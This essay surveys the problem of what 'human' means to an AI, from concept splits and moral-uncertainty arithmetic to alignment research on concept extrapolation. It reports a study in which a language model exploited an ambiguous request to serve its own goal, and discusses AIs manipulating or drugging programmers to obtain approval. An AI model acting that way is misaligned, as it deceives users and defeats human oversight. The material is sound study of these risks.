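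Arbital argues that people are in the same position with chimpanzees. In its example, a chimpanzee can plan and feel empathy, but has a smaller frontal cortex than a person and can't use recursive language, in which phrases contain other phrases of the same kind. A programmer who redefined "person" by traits like these would also be deciding whether chimpanzees count, perhaps without having thought about them.

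Arbital suggests that researchers may need to separate the formal problem from the moral one. They could first look for a rule that carries a goal over to the clear cases, such as carbon-12, and then for a way to recognize unclear cases and ask about them. For "human", ordinary people would clearly count, and chimpanzees would clearly not, since they fall outside the species on any usual biological test. The unclear cases would be beings with only some of the features of ordinary people, such as an upload with no body or an embryo with no mind.

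### Wentworth and Yudkowsky in 2024

How serious this is for a real AI depends partly on how closely its concepts resemble ours. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth looks for the smallest change to his beliefs that would lead him to Yudkowsky's much more pessimistic conclusions. His best guess is that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstractions hypothesis. Wentworth quotes a 2022 list of dangers in which Yudkowsky called AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale".

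Wentworth then considers what would follow if Yudkowsky were right and human concepts had no faithful translation into the AI's ontology. Developers couldn't give the AI human values or rely on it to follow instructions, because the words would refer to something else. They might not even be able to make it *corrigible*, meaning willing to let people correct it. If the AI cared about keeping humans around, it would care about its own version of "humans", and it would replace us with things that fit that version and need fewer resources. In such a world, Wentworth would consider a 99 percent chance of doom reasonable. He thinks there is a 10 to 20 percent chance that Yudkowsky is basically right.

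The assumption that no translation exists is a deliberate simplification. The more realistic worry is that a translation would exist but be so long in the AI's internal language that developers would need great precision to instill it.

A commenter doubted that an AI able to hold conversations with people could lack their concepts. Wentworth mostly agreed but, playing devil's advocate, gave the extreme case of an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. It could pass an exam by predicting which answers would lead the examiner to award marks, without thinking about the subject in human terms. Another participant pointed out that such an AI might track a real person's approval accurately while the person was there to be simulated, but would have to rely on whatever internal stand-in for a human it had learned once nobody was there.

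Yudkowsky's reply was milder than his 2022 list. He said he wouldn't be surprised to find that an AI had distinct thoughts about electrons, because concepts used purely to predict the natural world are likely to overlap with ours. He expects less overlap for concepts about what one can do with things, and the least for *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's makeup. His example is "easy to understand", which isn't a property of the environment. An AI that has nothing like human effort might instead sort problems by which of seven methods solves them. He considers both corrigibility and human values heavily reflective.

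He also doubted that current training methods could reliably point an AI at a chosen goal, even if the AI's ontology contained a good match for that goal. He guessed that this was the larger disagreement, but Wentworth replied that he had the same doubt.

One objection in the discussion is that human behavior depends on what goes on inside people, just as human values may. An AI that has to predict people therefore has good reason to represent their values, much as a teacher who knows the right answer can better predict students' mistakes. The same applies to "human", because whom a hospital or court treats as human is a fact about the world that an AI dealing with them will have to learn.

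This is a good reason to expect an AI to know where people draw the line, even if their values explain why they draw it there. Whether the AI would use that line in its own goals is a separate question. The objection is also weaker for cases nobody has considered, because the AI could only predict how people would argue about them, and the outcome might depend on who spoke first.

### Is "human" a predictive concept or a reflective one?

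One way to test a concept is to imagine a different thinker in the same world and see whether the concept's boundary moves. It would move for "easy to understand" but not for "electron". For "human", the answer depends on the case. A mind with no body and no feelings could still discover that bus drivers and newborn babies belong to a distinct group of living things, because they share ancestry, anatomy and nearly all their DNA. But it might have no reason to agree with us about whether an uploaded mind is human.

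One participant in the 2024 discussion gave "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as examples of concepts that aren't reflective. Another objected to "marriage". If a couple has both a civil divorce and a Catholic annulment, a priest may say that they were never married and a neighbor may say that they were. "Human" seems similar, since observers with different values would agree about most cases and disagree about a few.

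Who counts as "human" may also depend on who is using the word. According to Nautilus, the philosopher David Livingstone Smith argues that "human" is a folk concept rather than the name of a species, and that people apply it to those they regard as "our kind". If so, an AI could learn which beings people call human, or it could learn the rule "whatever is of my own kind", which would pick out other AIs.

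Wentworth's optimism seems better supported for "human" than for "human values". Even on Yudkowsky's account, an AI should have little trouble forming a category that contains ordinary people. The serious disagreement is about borderline cases.

### Do clusters make the edge unimportant?

A reader once asked Wentworth whether natural abstractions are any use for safety if the edge cases are what matter. An AI might learn "tree" well, yet people's survival might depend on whether a palm counts as one. Wentworth replied that words point to clusters, and that definitions are a poor attempt to cut around a cluster with straight lines. The natural abstraction is a summary of the cluster, such as its average and spread, so a definition can fail on an edge case even if the concept is fine.

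Two learners with slightly different data will summarize the cluster of humans slightly differently. An AI also has to act, which often requires a yes-or-no answer about whether something is human.

A small difference between two learners' estimates can make them disagree about whether a new being is human. Suppose a learner places all beings on one scale. Humans average 0 and other apes average 20, each with a standard deviation of 1, and both groups are equally common. The boundary is halfway between them, at 10. A second learner has nearly the same data but puts the apes' average at 20.4, so its boundary is at 10.2. The two learners agree about every known being. But for a new being at 10.1, the first learner gives odds of about 7 to 1 that it isn't human, and the second gives odds of nearly 8 to 1 that it is.

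Wentworth's answer still has some merit, because a cluster contains more information than a definition. The new being is about ten standard deviations from both averages, so either learner could notice that it is unlike anything in either group. A summary of the clusters can therefore identify an edge case, as Arbital requires, even though it can't determine how to classify it.

### What people mean by "humanness"

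If people's values determine the boundary of "human", an AI could try to follow those values. This would be simpler if people shared one concept of "human", but there is evidence that they use several.

Haslam, in *Dehumanization* (2006), distinguishes two senses of humanness. In three studies, participants rated whether personality traits were unique to humans and whether they were part of human nature. Across traits, the two ratings were either unrelated or negatively related. According to In-Mind's *Human, or Less than Human?*, written by members of the research team, people may see politeness as unique to humans but not part of human nature, curiosity as part of human nature but not unique to humans, imagination as both, and timidity as neither.

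In a study of three cultures, uniquely human traits distinguished people from animals, while human-nature traits, such as warmth and emotion, distinguished them from robots. A polite, rational android with no feelings would therefore be very human in the first sense but hardly human in the second.

Two groups can each rate themselves as more human than the other by using different senses of "human". In-Mind reports that white Australians attributed more human-nature traits to themselves than to Asian Australians, while Asian Australians attributed more uniquely human traits to themselves than to white Australians.

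What people consider essential to being human can also change when they learn about something that isn't human. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes an experiment by Monin and Santoro in which about 800 people read an article about either advances in AI or the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each of 20 attributes was to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes that machines seem to lack, such as personality and morality. Nothing about humans had changed, so if an AI took its concept of "human" from people's opinions, its own progress could change that concept.

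These studies are about which traits make someone seem human, and participants didn't have to decide who is human. A person could have a single concept of "human" that includes traits of both kinds.

### "Not a true human"

Phillips, in *'They're Not True Humans'* (2022), raises that objection to Haslam's results and looks for better evidence that "human" has two meanings. Phillips proposes that "human" is a *dual character concept*, which has two sets of criteria, one descriptive and one evaluative. "Scientist" is a standard example. Someone who runs experiments only for the paycheck is a scientist in one sense, but people tend to agree that in another sense he isn't.

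In the first experiment, 413 people each read about one character, who was either a man called Jim or an alien called Xanthon, and either very kind or a sadistic killer. They rated from 1 to 7 how natural two statements sounded. The first was that the character was biologically human but not "a true human after all", and the second was that the character was not biologically human but was a true human after all. The first statement scored 4.41 for the evil man, compared with 3.28 for the evil alien. The second scored 4.71 for the kind alien, compared with 3.43 for the kind man.

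Those comparisons are less convincing than they look because the first statement calls an alien biologically human and the second says that a man biologically isn't. People may have given low ratings just because part of the statement was false. The third experiment avoids this problem because its 700 participants all read about a human. The statement that he was not a true human scored 4.03 when he was evil, 3.83 when he had no emotions and about 2.75 when he had no intelligence. Moral character evidently matters more than intelligence for this sense of the word, but 4.03 is almost exactly the midpoint of the scale, so on average participants leaned neither way on whether even a murderer was a true human.

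The psychologist Paul Bloom objected that calling someone "not a true human" may only mean that he falls short of an ideal. Phillips tested this in *Normative Dehumanization and the Ordinary Concept of a True Human* with two characters. Michael has never done anything wrong, while William means well but sometimes lies or cheats. On a scale from 0 to 100, 204 participants rated Michael as closer to an ideal human (75.7 against 56.3) but William as more of a true human (83.8 against 64.8), so they didn't use "true human" to mean only "ideal human".

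An AI that learned "human" from the way people talk could pick up this evaluative sense, with dangerous results. Phillips begins the 2022 paper with a 1993 attack on the Roma of Hadareni, a Romanian village, in which a mob burned thirteen houses and killed three people. One attacker later said she wasn't guilty of murder because her victims were "not really people". Smith thinks people like her hold contradictory beliefs about their victims, while Phillips suggests they use "human" in two senses. On either account, letting people's values decide who counts as human could exclude the people who most need protection.

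### Are humans animals?

Children separate humans from other living things from an early age. In *One animal among many?*, Leddon, Waxman and colleagues asked 160 children in three American communities to correct the mistakes of a doll that was "just learning about things". The table shows the share of children who agreed when the doll said that humans are animals.

| Community | Ages 5–6 | Ages 9–10 |
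|---|---|---|
| Rural, European American | 4% | 42% |
| Rural, Native American (Menominee) | 3% | 17% |
| Urban, mixed (Chicago) | 13% | 27% |

At least 90 percent of the children in every group agreed that cows are animals. Most of the older children agreed that humans are mammals and that mammals are animals, but denied that humans are animals. This was also true of the Menominee children, although in their community's creation story humans come from animals.

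This is partly because "animal" has two meanings in English, one that includes humans and one that doesn't. Nearly all the children knew that humans and cows are both alive, so they weren't denying every biological similarity. But the ambiguity of "animal" doesn't fully explain the separation. In *The Human Animal*, Coley showed children and undergraduates sets of a human, another primate and some other animal, and asked which two were the same kind of thing. Every age group, including the undergraduates, treated humans as a separate kind.

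That separation can depend on the situation, however. Waxman, Herrmann and colleagues (2014), in *Humans (really) are animals*, told 62 five-year-olds from the Chicago area that either people or dogs have something called "andro" inside them. The researchers then read to each child for three minutes from either a story about bears that wear clothes and talk or an encyclopedia with photographs of real bears. Among children who had learned that dogs have andro, 94 percent of those who heard the encyclopedia thought that bears have it too, compared with 69 percent of those who heard the story. Children who had learned that people have andro usually thought that bears have it too, whichever book they heard.

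With about 15 children in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the result suggests that five-year-olds can think of humans either as one animal among many or as the standard for judging the others. Earlier work by the same group found that neither urban three-year-olds nor rural five-year-olds treat humans as the standard, so children probably learn to do so from the people and books around them.

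None of these experiments tested boundary cases. They show that people readily recognize humans as a group but don't have one fixed view of how that group relates to everything else. The ready recognition fits the wide gap between us and other living species.

### A word for "people" in every language

The linguists Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard claim that every language has a word or phrase for "people". They count it among about 65 simple meanings that all languages share and that cannot be defined in simpler terms. Another is "someone", which can also apply to a god or a spirit. If they are right, languages everywhere distinguish humans from the broader category of beings with minds.

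Languages differ in whether their word for "animal" can include humans. The Indonesian word never does, and Indonesian has no single word for the category that contains both humans and other animals.

This is limited evidence that "people" is a more natural category than "animal". Wierzbicka, Goddard and their colleagues have studied a few dozen languages in detail, out of about 7,000. They also allow the word for "people" to have other meanings, which makes the claim harder to refute. "Inuit", for example, means "people" and is also the name of one people. So a language can have the word even if its speakers don't always apply it to everyone. And because every speaker is human and has reason to be interested in other humans, the claim doesn't show whether a very different mind would form the category.

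### How much can the facts settle?

Facts are enough to settle whether almost anyone alive is human. A newborn baby, a bus driver and a person with Down syndrome all have human parents, human bodies and human DNA, and an AI could classify them correctly without sharing anyone's values. Facts also narrow harder disputes. For example, families who disagree about ending life support usually want to know whether the patient has any chance of waking up.

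People can also choose a factual boundary for moral reasons. *Neanderthals as familiar strangers and the human spark* describes how people have often reserved the word "human" for a favored few. After the Second World War, UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, issued a statement meant to replace the ranking of human populations with a belief in their unity and equality. Adopting species membership as the test is a moral choice, but a geneticist can then apply the test without approving of the person being tested. It includes murderers and members of hated minorities, whom a test for "true humans" would exclude.

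A test for species membership can't settle every question. Under such a test, whether Neanderthals count as human depends on whether biologists class them as a separate species, and an uploaded mind has no cells to examine. Human embryos belong to the species, but many people who accept this deny that embryos have the same claim to protection as a child.

A rescue robot that can't tell whether a shape in the rubble is a person or a dog can move closer and look again. But it could know every fact about an uploaded mind and still not know whether its instruction to save humans applies, because the people who wrote the instruction may never have decided.

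## What follows if the concept splits into several candidates?

After a refinement, an AI might have several *candidate concepts*, each of which could replace its old concept of "human". Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher at Aligned AI, told the AI safety podcast AXRP (2022) that old concepts in physics often have a single clear successor. But the everyday idea of temperature has at least two: the quantity that physicists define through energy and entropy, and the feeling of heat or cold. A metal bench and a wooden one can have the same temperature in the physicists' sense and feel very different.

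"Human" has at least three candidates:

1. The *organism concept* covers living bodies of human descent.
2. The *mind concept* covers anything that thinks, feels and remembers as humans do, whether it runs on a brain or a computer.
3. The *usage concept* covers whatever people call human.

The organism and mind concepts can separate because each explains different observations, as the example of uploaded minds showed. The usage concept comes from predicting what people will say. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* uses trees as an example. People have a mental procedure for deciding whether something is a tree, and an AI that has to predict their answers benefits from modeling that procedure, including its mistakes. If a fake tree fools people, a model of their procedure will also classify it as a tree. The AI has less reason to model the category people are trying to identify, which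 is real trees.

The table shows how each concept classifies four beings. The imitation is a machine that looks and talks like a person but has no thoughts or feelings.

| Being | Organism concept | Mind concept | Usage concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult | Human | Human | Human |
| Permanently unconscious patient | Human | Not human | Usually human |
| Uploaded mind | Not human | Human | People disagree |
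| Convincing imitation | Not human | Not human | Human until someone finds out |

### When the split starts to matter

Suppose an AI judges each plan by how many humans will be alive afterwards, and weights each candidate by its *credence*, the probability it gives to that candidate being the right one:

score(plan) = the sum of credence(c) × number of humans according to c, over every candidate c

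If all the candidates agree on the number for each plan, that number is the plan's score, because the credences add up to 1. The AI will then choose the same plan whatever its credences are. A split is also harmless if the candidates disagree only about beings that no available plan affects. For example, a delivery drone that has to avoid a crowd doesn't need to determine whether an unconscious patient in a distant hospital counts as human.

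The split matters as soon as the AI's choices change the number of beings that only some of the candidate concepts count as human. A hospital system that allocates intensive-care beds already makes such choices on a small scale, and an AI that can create new beings could make them on a very large scale.

Armstrong thinks human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and everything else is fairly clear. People fight hardest over cases where the line is unclear, such as embryos. If large numbers of Neanderthals were still alive, he says, the idea of human rights would be more complicated, partly because they might not value some of the things we do. He suggests people could draw the boundary widely or avoid creating beings that would undermine it.

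An AI might do the opposite if such beings scored well, as in the earlier example of tiny robots with painted smiles. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) explains that if a system's goal depends only on the number of happy-looking, human-shaped objects, it has no reason to keep their size or moral worth at the usual level.

### Whom to protect, and whose values to follow

An AI's instructions can use "human" to say whom the AI should protect or whose values it should work out and act on. The same candidate may not suit both roles. An unconscious patient may need protection but has no new wishes to express. A person's upload might remember all of that person's wishes, even if the designers decided that switching it off would not kill a human.

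Mistakes also have different effects in the two roles. If an AI wrongly protects an imitation, it wastes resources and may neglect someone who needs them. If it wrongly includes the imitation in the extrapolation base, the imitation's apparent wishes help determine the AI's goals, and those goals affect every later decision, including whom to protect. A sound extrapolation base could correct a mistake about protection, because the people in it would want the AI to fix it, but there is no comparable way to correct a mistake in the base itself.

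### Fifty thousand to one

Suppose the resources that support one biological person could run a million uploads. An AI gives 95 percent credence to the organism concept and 5 percent to the mind concept. If it spends the resources on a biological person, both concepts count one human. If it spends them on uploads, the expected number of humans is

0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 50,000

An AI that wanted as many humans as possible would therefore choose the uploads, even though it was 95 percent sure that none of them was human.

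The conclusion doesn't depend on a figure as extreme as a million uploads. A resting human body uses about 100 watts, so a million uploads sharing that power would get only a ten-thousandth of a watt each. But with 5 percent credence, the uploads outweigh one person once that person's resources can run more than 20 of them. Twenty uploads would get 5 watts each, about a quarter of what a brain uses.

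An AI whose goal is only to protect people who are already alive has no reason to create uploads, but the same arithmetic could still apply in an emergency. If a flood threatened a town of 40,000 people and a data center with a million uploads, the data center would count as 50,000 expected humans, so the AI would save it first.

Copies could outvote everyone else in the extrapolation base. About 8 billion people are alive, and the resources of 8,000 people would be enough to run 8 billion copies of one person. If each upload had a full vote, those copies would have as many votes as everyone alive. If the AI gave each copy only a twentieth of a vote, because of its 5 percent credence, it would take 160 billion copies, which need the resources of 160,000 people, or 0.002 percent of the population.

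Extrapolating what humankind would want means finding where people's wishes agree. Copies of one person would agree with one another almost perfectly, so a method that rewards agreement could give them even more influence than a simple vote would.

Designers could limit the base to people alive on a certain date, as Arbital's definition does by including only existing humans, but this would exclude everyone born later. They could instead give each original person one share, to be divided among any copies. That division would become harder to defend over time, since two copies that had lived apart for fifty years could have as little in common as two siblings.

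### Rules for choosing a plan

The easiest rule is to keep the simplest candidate that fits the training data. This works well when only one candidate is a plausible successor to the original concept. Armstrong's example is a car painted a new color, which is obviously still a car.

A system that learns the simplest pattern in its data fails when that pattern is not the one the designers meant. Fortune (2023) attributes the death of a woman hit by an Uber self-driving car in Arizona in 2018 to this kind of failure. By its account, the training data showed pedestrians only in crosswalks, so the software learned to recognize crosswalks, and the woman was crossing elsewhere. That account simplifies a crash with several causes, but it shows how a system's concept could work for nearly every pedestrian and still miss someone crossing outside a crosswalk.

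*Weighting by credence* works well when the candidates count similar numbers of beings as human. If a rescue robot gave 5 percent credence to the mind concept and found one upload and one person in a burning building, it would save the person first. But a candidate with low credence can determine the decision if it counts enough beings as human. The credences are also hard to justify, because no experiment could show that an upload has a 5 percent chance of being human.

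An AI could prevent large numbers from dominating by normalizing the candidates' scales before weighting them. For example, it could score plans under each candidate from 0 for the worst available plan to 1 for the best. In the choice between one biological person and a million uploads, the person scores 1 and the uploads 0 under the organism concept, and the scores are reversed under the mind concept. After weighting, the person scores 0.95 and the uploads 0.05.

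The trouble with this rule is that an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose plan A saves all 100 patients in a hospital, and plan B saves 99 of them and a million uploads. If these are the only plans, the organism concept gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, so A wins by 0.95 to 0.05. Now add plan C, which saves nobody. C becomes the worst plan, so the organism concept gives B 0.99 instead of 0, and B's total rises to

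0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.99

A's total is still about 0.95, so the AI now lets a patient die. That may be right or wrong, but the mere possibility of saving nobody shouldn't decide the matter.

Another way to limit the influence of large numbers is a *moral parliament*, in which each view gets delegates in proportion to its credence and the delegates negotiate. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue for a parliamentary approach to alignment. If the organism concept had 95 delegates and the mind concept had 5, the delegates might agree to spend 5 percent of resources on uploads.

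Armstrong suggests a formula that can give much the same result. It assumes diminishing returns, so that each extra human adds less to the score than the one before, for example by adding logarithms of the counts. If the AI spends a share x of its resources on uploads and weights the logarithms by credence, it maximizes approximately

0.95 × log(1 − x) + 0.05 × log(1,000,000 × x)

The best value of x is 0.05. The million makes no difference, because it only adds a constant to the score.

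Armstrong calls this kind of combination a placeholder for a full method and doesn't claim it always works. It fails when one candidate goal rewards something another penalizes, such as extreme suffering. It also rules out any plan that scores zero on even one candidate, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If the usage concept were on the list, the AI would devote part of its resources to convincing imitations.

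A more cautious AI could *act only where all the candidates agree*. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) proposes something similar, called *conservative concepts*. If you show an AI 10,000 screwdrivers and ask it to make another, you want a fairly ordinary one, not a tiny one that is cheap to produce and technically fits the definition. One way to get this is to limit the concept to things that clearly belong. If an AI with such a concept of "human" had to settle another planet with humans, it would send ordinary people instead of uploads or imitations.

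The same rule would be dangerous for deciding whom to protect. An AI that protected only beings that every candidate includes would abandon the unconscious patient, because the mind concept excludes her. Each additional candidate could exclude more people. Requiring agreement before any action doesn't solve this, because the AI would let the patient die if her ventilator failed and the candidates disagreed about repairing it.

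The opposite rule is to *include every being that any candidate includes*. This protects the patient and the upload, and it works best for prohibitions. An AI that must not kill humans loses little by also sparing an imitation. But if it has to provide for everyone included, easily made uploads could use up its resources. People could also exploit the rule. A gang could surround its weapons store with imitations to keep a police robot away, and anyone who could manufacture imitations could add votes to the extrapolation base.

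### Getting an AI to notice the alternatives

All of these rules except the first need a list of candidates. Ordinary training usually produces only one, because once a network has learned a pattern that fits its data, nothing in training pushes it to learn another. Taylor and colleagues illustrate this with an old parable about a network that was supposed to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The pictures of Soviet tanks were all taken on a sunny day and those of American tanks on a cloudy day, so the network learned to recognize brightness.

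*Inductive ambiguity identification* is the problem of getting a learner to notice cases missing from its data, such as Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and to ask what to do about them. One partial solution is *KWIK learning* ("knows what it knows"). The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the evidence so far, answers only when they all agree, and otherwise asks a person. Each answer from the person rules out at least one hypothesis, so a learner with three simple hypotheses needs to ask at most twice.

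Asking about cases where the candidates disagree works only if the right concept is on the AI's list. Suppose the designers want the AI to count both living human bodies and human-like minds as human, but its list contains only the organism, mind and usage concepts. Suppose also that people have come to call uploads human. The AI asks about the unconscious patient, is told she is human, and drops the mind concept. It asks about an upload, is told it is human too, and drops the organism concept. Only the usage concept remains, so the AI finds no more disagreements and will treat convincing imitations as human without asking anyone.

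If the list is long, people may also stop answering before the system asks about the differences that matter. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking whether wind patterns matter and its second week asking about differences in elevation. By the time it asks whether the human-shaped things need brains, its programmers have lost interest. People find it obvious that brains matter more than the weather, but a system that has only a list of untested differences may have no basis for asking about brains first.

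Armstrong and his colleagues work on a related problem, *concept extrapolation*. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes this as extending a concept, feature or goal safely from one context to a more general one. For "human", Armstrong suggests pointing to the people alive today as examples. Designers could add brain-dead people as beings with many human features, and tell the AI that apes are more like humans than ants are. The AI would then work out the possible extensions and choose between them or find a cautious mixture.

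Which extensions an AI finds depends on what else it sees. In Armstrong's example, each picture shows the same digit twice, one above the other. A person would classify the pictures by the top digit or the bottom one, but a program could use any small piece of either digit, which gives it hundreds of ways to classify them. If the program then sees unlabeled pictures with a zero above a one, the distinction between top and bottom becomes useful. If it sees pictures in which only the left half of a digit has changed, it will look for a different distinction. By the same logic, an AI that had never encountered anything like an upload might not separate the mind concept from the organism concept.

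### Experiments with two candidates

The best demonstration so far uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters to reach a coin. In training, the coin is always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) trained an ordinary agent this way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.1 percent of them, but mostly by accident, since a policy that just kept moving right, with random jumps, got it in 55.5 percent.

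The researchers then used their own method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). Their agent explored 50 levels with the coin in new places, without receiving any reward, and produced two hypotheses about its goal that matched "get the coin" and "go right". An agent that maximized the average of the two got the coin in 65.4 percent of levels. When a person looked at a picture illustrating each goal and picked the right one, the agent got the coin in 71.7 percent.

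This is encouraging for "flag and ask", because one choice between two pictures made a clear difference. But the person already knew that the goal was the coin. If an AI showed its designers a picture of an upload, they might not know which answer they wanted. Averaging also had an easy task, since each goal was worth at most one point and an agent could usually get the coin and then go right. In a choice between one person and a million uploads, the value of each option has no such limit, and the AI can't choose both.

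*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method works for classifiers. Two classifiers learn from the same labeled examples, so they agree on those. The method then finds the unlabeled examples on which they already disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently there. It leaves the other unlabeled examples alone, which should avoid creating artificial disagreements. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee et al.) describes a similar two-stage approach, in which a few extra labels are used to choose between the hypotheses.

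In one test, the training data were photographs of land birds and water birds, mostly against matching backgrounds, with labels only for the birds. One of ACE's classifiers learned to identify the bird with 92.8 percent accuracy, compared with 84.7 percent for an ordinary classifier. ACE's other classifier learned to identify the background with 90.7 percent accuracy. On the combination of bird and background where each method was least accurate, ACE scored 70.9 percent and the ordinary classifier scored 51.1 percent.

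ACE also did well at spotting faked measurements, which is similar to telling a person from a convincing imitation. In a test of whether a diamond was really in a vault or the sensors only made it look that way, ACE scored within one percentage point of the best method.

The method depends on how often the candidates disagree. Daniels and colleagues varied the rate of disagreement from 10 to 100 percent of the unlabeled examples. A version of ACE built to assume a rate of at least 50 percent did poorly when the true rate was lower. For "human", the rate is close to zero, because nearly every being an AI observes is either clearly human or clearly not. Researchers would have to add many invented boundary cases, and they would miss any they didn't think of.

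The classifiers can also disagree about something irrelevant, such as whether a photograph has a border, while both do well on the labeled examples. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (OOD means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data) found that generating a larger number of diverse hypotheses did not fix the practical weaknesses of such methods. In standard tests, using the second-best learning algorithm instead of the best one lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points.

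Another argument is that an AI can't know when to ask without knowing what people value. It grew out of work on how to get an AI to report what it knows when the cameras show something false, a problem posed in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). Suppose a robot surgeon turned a dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would look healthy but would starve, because it couldn't digest any food on Earth. If the robot did the same to a diamond, nobody would mind. The change is the same in both cases, so the robot can tell which one it needs to ask about only if it knows what people want from dogs and from diamonds.

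A reasonable reply is that an AI doesn't need to classify strange cases that it can avoid producing. A robot surgeon could stick to operations that leave a dog clearly healthy, and an AI could similarly avoid creating beings that are neither clearly human nor clearly something else. This would leave far fewer hard questions, but it wouldn't help with the case of the unconscious patient, who already exists.

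### Can an AI just ask?

In Yudkowsky's example of a paperclip-making AI, the programmer could tell the AI to ask him whether something counts as a paperclip and see if he says yes. Yudkowsky objected that "ask", "me" and "say yes" are concepts too, and that the AI could get them wrong in the same way. It might treat drugging the programmer until he agrees as asking him, or treat a recording of his voice as a yes.

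The circularity is worse for "human" because an AI that has to ask a human whether imitations are human must already know who counts as human. If it used the usage concept, it could ask an imitation.

Describing a person precisely doesn't fully solve the problem. One reader of Yudkowsky's argument imagined describing himself to the AI by his DNA, brain scans and a record of his life. In his scenario, the AI then meets another powerful AI that is simulating vast numbers of beings who fit the description but want something quite different. Because these beings far outnumber him, the first AI adopts their goals.

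The best reply to Yudkowsky is that an AI need not have created any uploads when it first asks about them. At that point, the programmer at the keyboard is human under every candidate concept, so designers could fix the list of people to consult and never let the AI extend it. The concept "me" would then only have to cover ordinary cases. But this doesn't protect the concepts "ask" and "say yes", because an AI could still mislead or pressure the people on the list.

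Soares suggests marking part of the AI's world model as the model of its operator and reading the operator's preferences from there. An AI with a detailed model of people probably has enough information to work out, without asking, that they care more about brains than about breezes. But the designers would still need to find the right part of the model, and the marker would have to keep working as the model changed.

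Explaining the request in words may not help either. According to *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, the AI would still have to work out what the words refer to. A commenter replied that an AI trained with a person in the loop, for example to cut down a tree, would have to learn how human words connect to the real world. The response was that the person could still approve of the wrong thing if the AI replaced the tree with a papier-mâché copy.

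Armstrong sees willingness to accept correction as a case of concept extrapolation. People already know what a well-intentioned assistant is like, and the task is to extend that idea to an AI far more capable than any human assistant. On this view, an AI that asks people still has to extrapolate a concept, but the concept is "well-intentioned assistant" instead of "human". That is an improvement only if "well-intentioned assistant" has fewer dangerous boundary cases.

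An AI that notices an ambiguity may also prefer not to mention it. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) tested models on requests that conflicted with another goal. In one example, Llama 3.1 70B recognized that "some" could mean different amounts, and reasoned about which reading would satisfy the user while serving its other goal. An AI that would benefit from counting uploads as human could likewise choose a candidate concept that includes them.

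Even if the AI honestly asks people whether uploads are human, there may be no good answer. If people disagree, the AI has to decide whose answer to follow. If it follows the majority, it has in effect adopted the usage concept for that case, and the result could depend on how it phrased the question.

### What did the old word refer to?

Suppose designers wrote "protect all humans" long before anyone's mind was uploaded. Perhaps the word "humans" already included or excluded uploaded minds, and the AI only has to find out which. The philosopher Hartry Field denied that such questions always have an answer.

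Field's example in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (Field, 1973) is Isaac Newton's word "mass". Modern physics distinguishes proper mass, which is the same for every observer, from relativistic mass, which increases with speed. At the speed of a passenger jet, the two differ by less than one part in a trillion, so Newton had no reason to separate them. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field held that Newton's word did not definitely refer to either quantity but *partially referred* to both, which philosophers also call *partial denotation*.

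Newton's statements about mass could still be true. Such a statement is true if it is true for both quantities, false if it is false for both, and neither if it is true for only one. *Supervaluation* applies the same idea to vague words in general. A sentence is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making its words precise, false if false under every one, and otherwise neither.

If the organism and mind concepts are both acceptable readings of "human", then "the nurse is human" is true because it holds under both, while "the upload is human" is neither true nor false because it holds only under the mind reading. "Either the upload is human or it isn't" is still true, since it holds under each reading. An AI that was certain of this sentence might keep looking for a fact that settles which half is right, although there is none.

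This also affects the arithmetic about a million uploads. If there is no fact about whether the old word included uploads, a credence of 5 percent can't be the probability that it did. It could still be a moral judgment that an upload should count for a twentieth as much as a person. But the designers never made that judgment, and an AI that multiplied by it would not be following their instruction more carefully.

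An instruction can't be true or false, but an AI can try to obey it under every acceptable reading. What this requires depends on the instruction:

- To obey "never kill a human", the AI has to spare every being that any reading includes.
- To obey "settle this planet with humans", it has to send only beings that every reading includes.
- To obey "act on the wishes of all humans and nobody else", it would have to both count and ignore an upload's wishes, which is impossible.

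So the wide and narrow rules each have a proper use, but neither solves the problem of the extrapolation base. The result also depends on which readings of "human" are acceptable. If the usage concept were among them, the AI could never destroy a convincing imitation. The designers could reasonably reject that reading, because people who discover that an imitation has fooled them usually say they were wrong to call it human.

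Supervaluation gives no guidance when the AI can't satisfy every reading at once. In the flood, the AI can't save both the town and the data center, so under the mind concept it fails to protect some humans whatever it does. Someone has to decide how much the uploads count. If Field's view is right, that decision would add to the old instruction rather than uncover what it meant, so whoever makes it should have the authority to change the AI's goals.

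If nobody decides which candidate "human" refers to, different AI systems may learn different ones in training. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the written principles that developers give AI systems to laws, and warns that ambiguity in interpreting them carries over into training. Two AIs with the same instruction to protect humans could then disagree about whether to save the town or the data center.
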